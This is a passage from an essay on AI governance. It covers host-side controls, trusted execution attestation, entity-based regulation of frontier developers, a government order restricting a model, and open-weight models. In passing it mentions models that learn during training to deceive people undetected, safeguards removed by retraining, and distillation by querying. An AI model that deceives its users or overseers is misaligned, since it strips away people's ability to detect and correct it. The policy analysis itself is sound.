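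Enforcing a list of supported countries also depends on where a connection appears to come from, and many Chinese scientists seem to have got around OpenAI's list. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities by querying them systematically. A provider is better placed to look for that pattern than a laboratory's own network administrators, because it handles every prompt and they work for the laboratory. But the provider may see only what look like ordinary accounts with addresses in permitted countries, and it will have answered many of the queries before a pattern emerges.

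A company can run a model that another company developed. When an American cloud company rents out DeepSeek's published weights, DeepSeek has no control over that copy, but the cloud company can check its customers, limit their use and switch the model off. Regulators could treat such hosts much as they treat banks, which must identify their customers and keep records for investigators. Ansari points out that these rules are harder to apply to prompts than to training, where a few large customers book computers for long periods. Prompts come in enormous numbers, and software generates many of them.

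Hosts might eventually be able to verify the suppliers' declarations on which the DeepSeek order depends. A processor with a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. A host could use this to prove which model answered a request, so the agency would no longer have to take the supplier's word. Ansari estimates that the technique is two to three years from general use. Google already rents out the necessary machines, but none of the four vendors offers such proofs with its main model services.

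None of the 20 controls is adequate against a capable state that runs a model on its own servers. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it. The host applies the remaining controls, so they are lost when users host the model themselves.

### The case for regulating developers

The June order named two models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and all of their risky activities. As an illustration, they suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on such research. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at that level.

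Part of the case for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that rules that pick out models go out of date. A vetoed Californian bill would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the limit. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a research secret from a foreign spy, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Regulators supervise banks as companies for a similar reason, since a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

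Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of putting the burden on users. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the organisations that later use it have little chance of noticing. Rules on use also reach far more people. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They fear that such paperwork would deter firms from using AI at all.

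The Texas example is a good argument against broad duties to assess every use, but a weaker one against narrow duties that a gateway can carry out. The Australian infrastructure operators could block DeepSeek without understanding how the model worked. Ball and Ramakrishnan also limit their proposal to the dangers of the most advanced systems and accept that some uses may need their own rules. Supervising Anthropic would not show whether a recruiter had read the 200 CVs that Claude ranked for her.

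After the shutdown, Anthropic made promises about testing, reporting and research across future models that resemble the supervision Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. Permanent supervision of this kind might have spared customers the shock of 12 June, because officials who already knew the company's safeguards could have judged Amazon's report before acting on it.

Reddie notes that many developers have argued that the law should focus on users and on access further down the chain, rather than on developers, because their technology stays on American servers. That would move the burden to their customers. But the June order showed that a developer who must restrict access by nationality has only crude ways to do it.

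### Foreign developers and published weights

Commerce needed only one letter because Anthropic is an American company. The same letter to DeepSeek or Alibaba would have achieved very little. A Chinese company that spent $1 billion a year might meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, but American inspectors could not inspect its offices. Direct penalties would not deter such a company, so the case meets Kraakman's first condition for turning to gatekeepers.

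Most governments are in that position with every leading developer. Italy could get OpenAI to change its service because OpenAI wanted Italian customers, but a developer that does not care about a country's market has no such reason to comply. Hacker and colleagues' argument for regulating deployers is strongest in such cases, because a government can always fine a hospital or bank on its own territory.

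The order also affected deployers abroad, whose governments had no part in the decision. A hospital in Manchester whose software called Fable 5 directly would have started getting errors in the middle of the night. A gateway like PayPal's, even one installed to satisfy a regulator, could have switched the software to another provider's model if someone had already tested it.

Developers cannot switch off a model once its weights are published. Reddie says open-weight models have so far escaped export controls because nobody can contain them once they are public. If the best open-weight models stay as close behind the best closed models as Epoch AI estimated, permanently withdrawing a closed model would keep its abilities from most determined users for only a few more months. In June, Anthropic said that other companies' models, including one from Moonshot AI in China, could already do what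 had worried the government.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the spread of dangerous abilities to smaller developers one of the more serious objections to their proposal, and admit they have no very good answer to it. They think this spread might make rules on who may possess or use powerful models necessary, but that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They would spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of the most advanced models.

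Applying such rules to employers would be less intrusive than applying them in private homes. An organisation already decides which software its computers may run, and a regulator can ask to see the list without searching anyone's house. This would bring a good deal of ordinary professional use of open-weight models under some supervision, but it would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from running a model on their own powerful computer.
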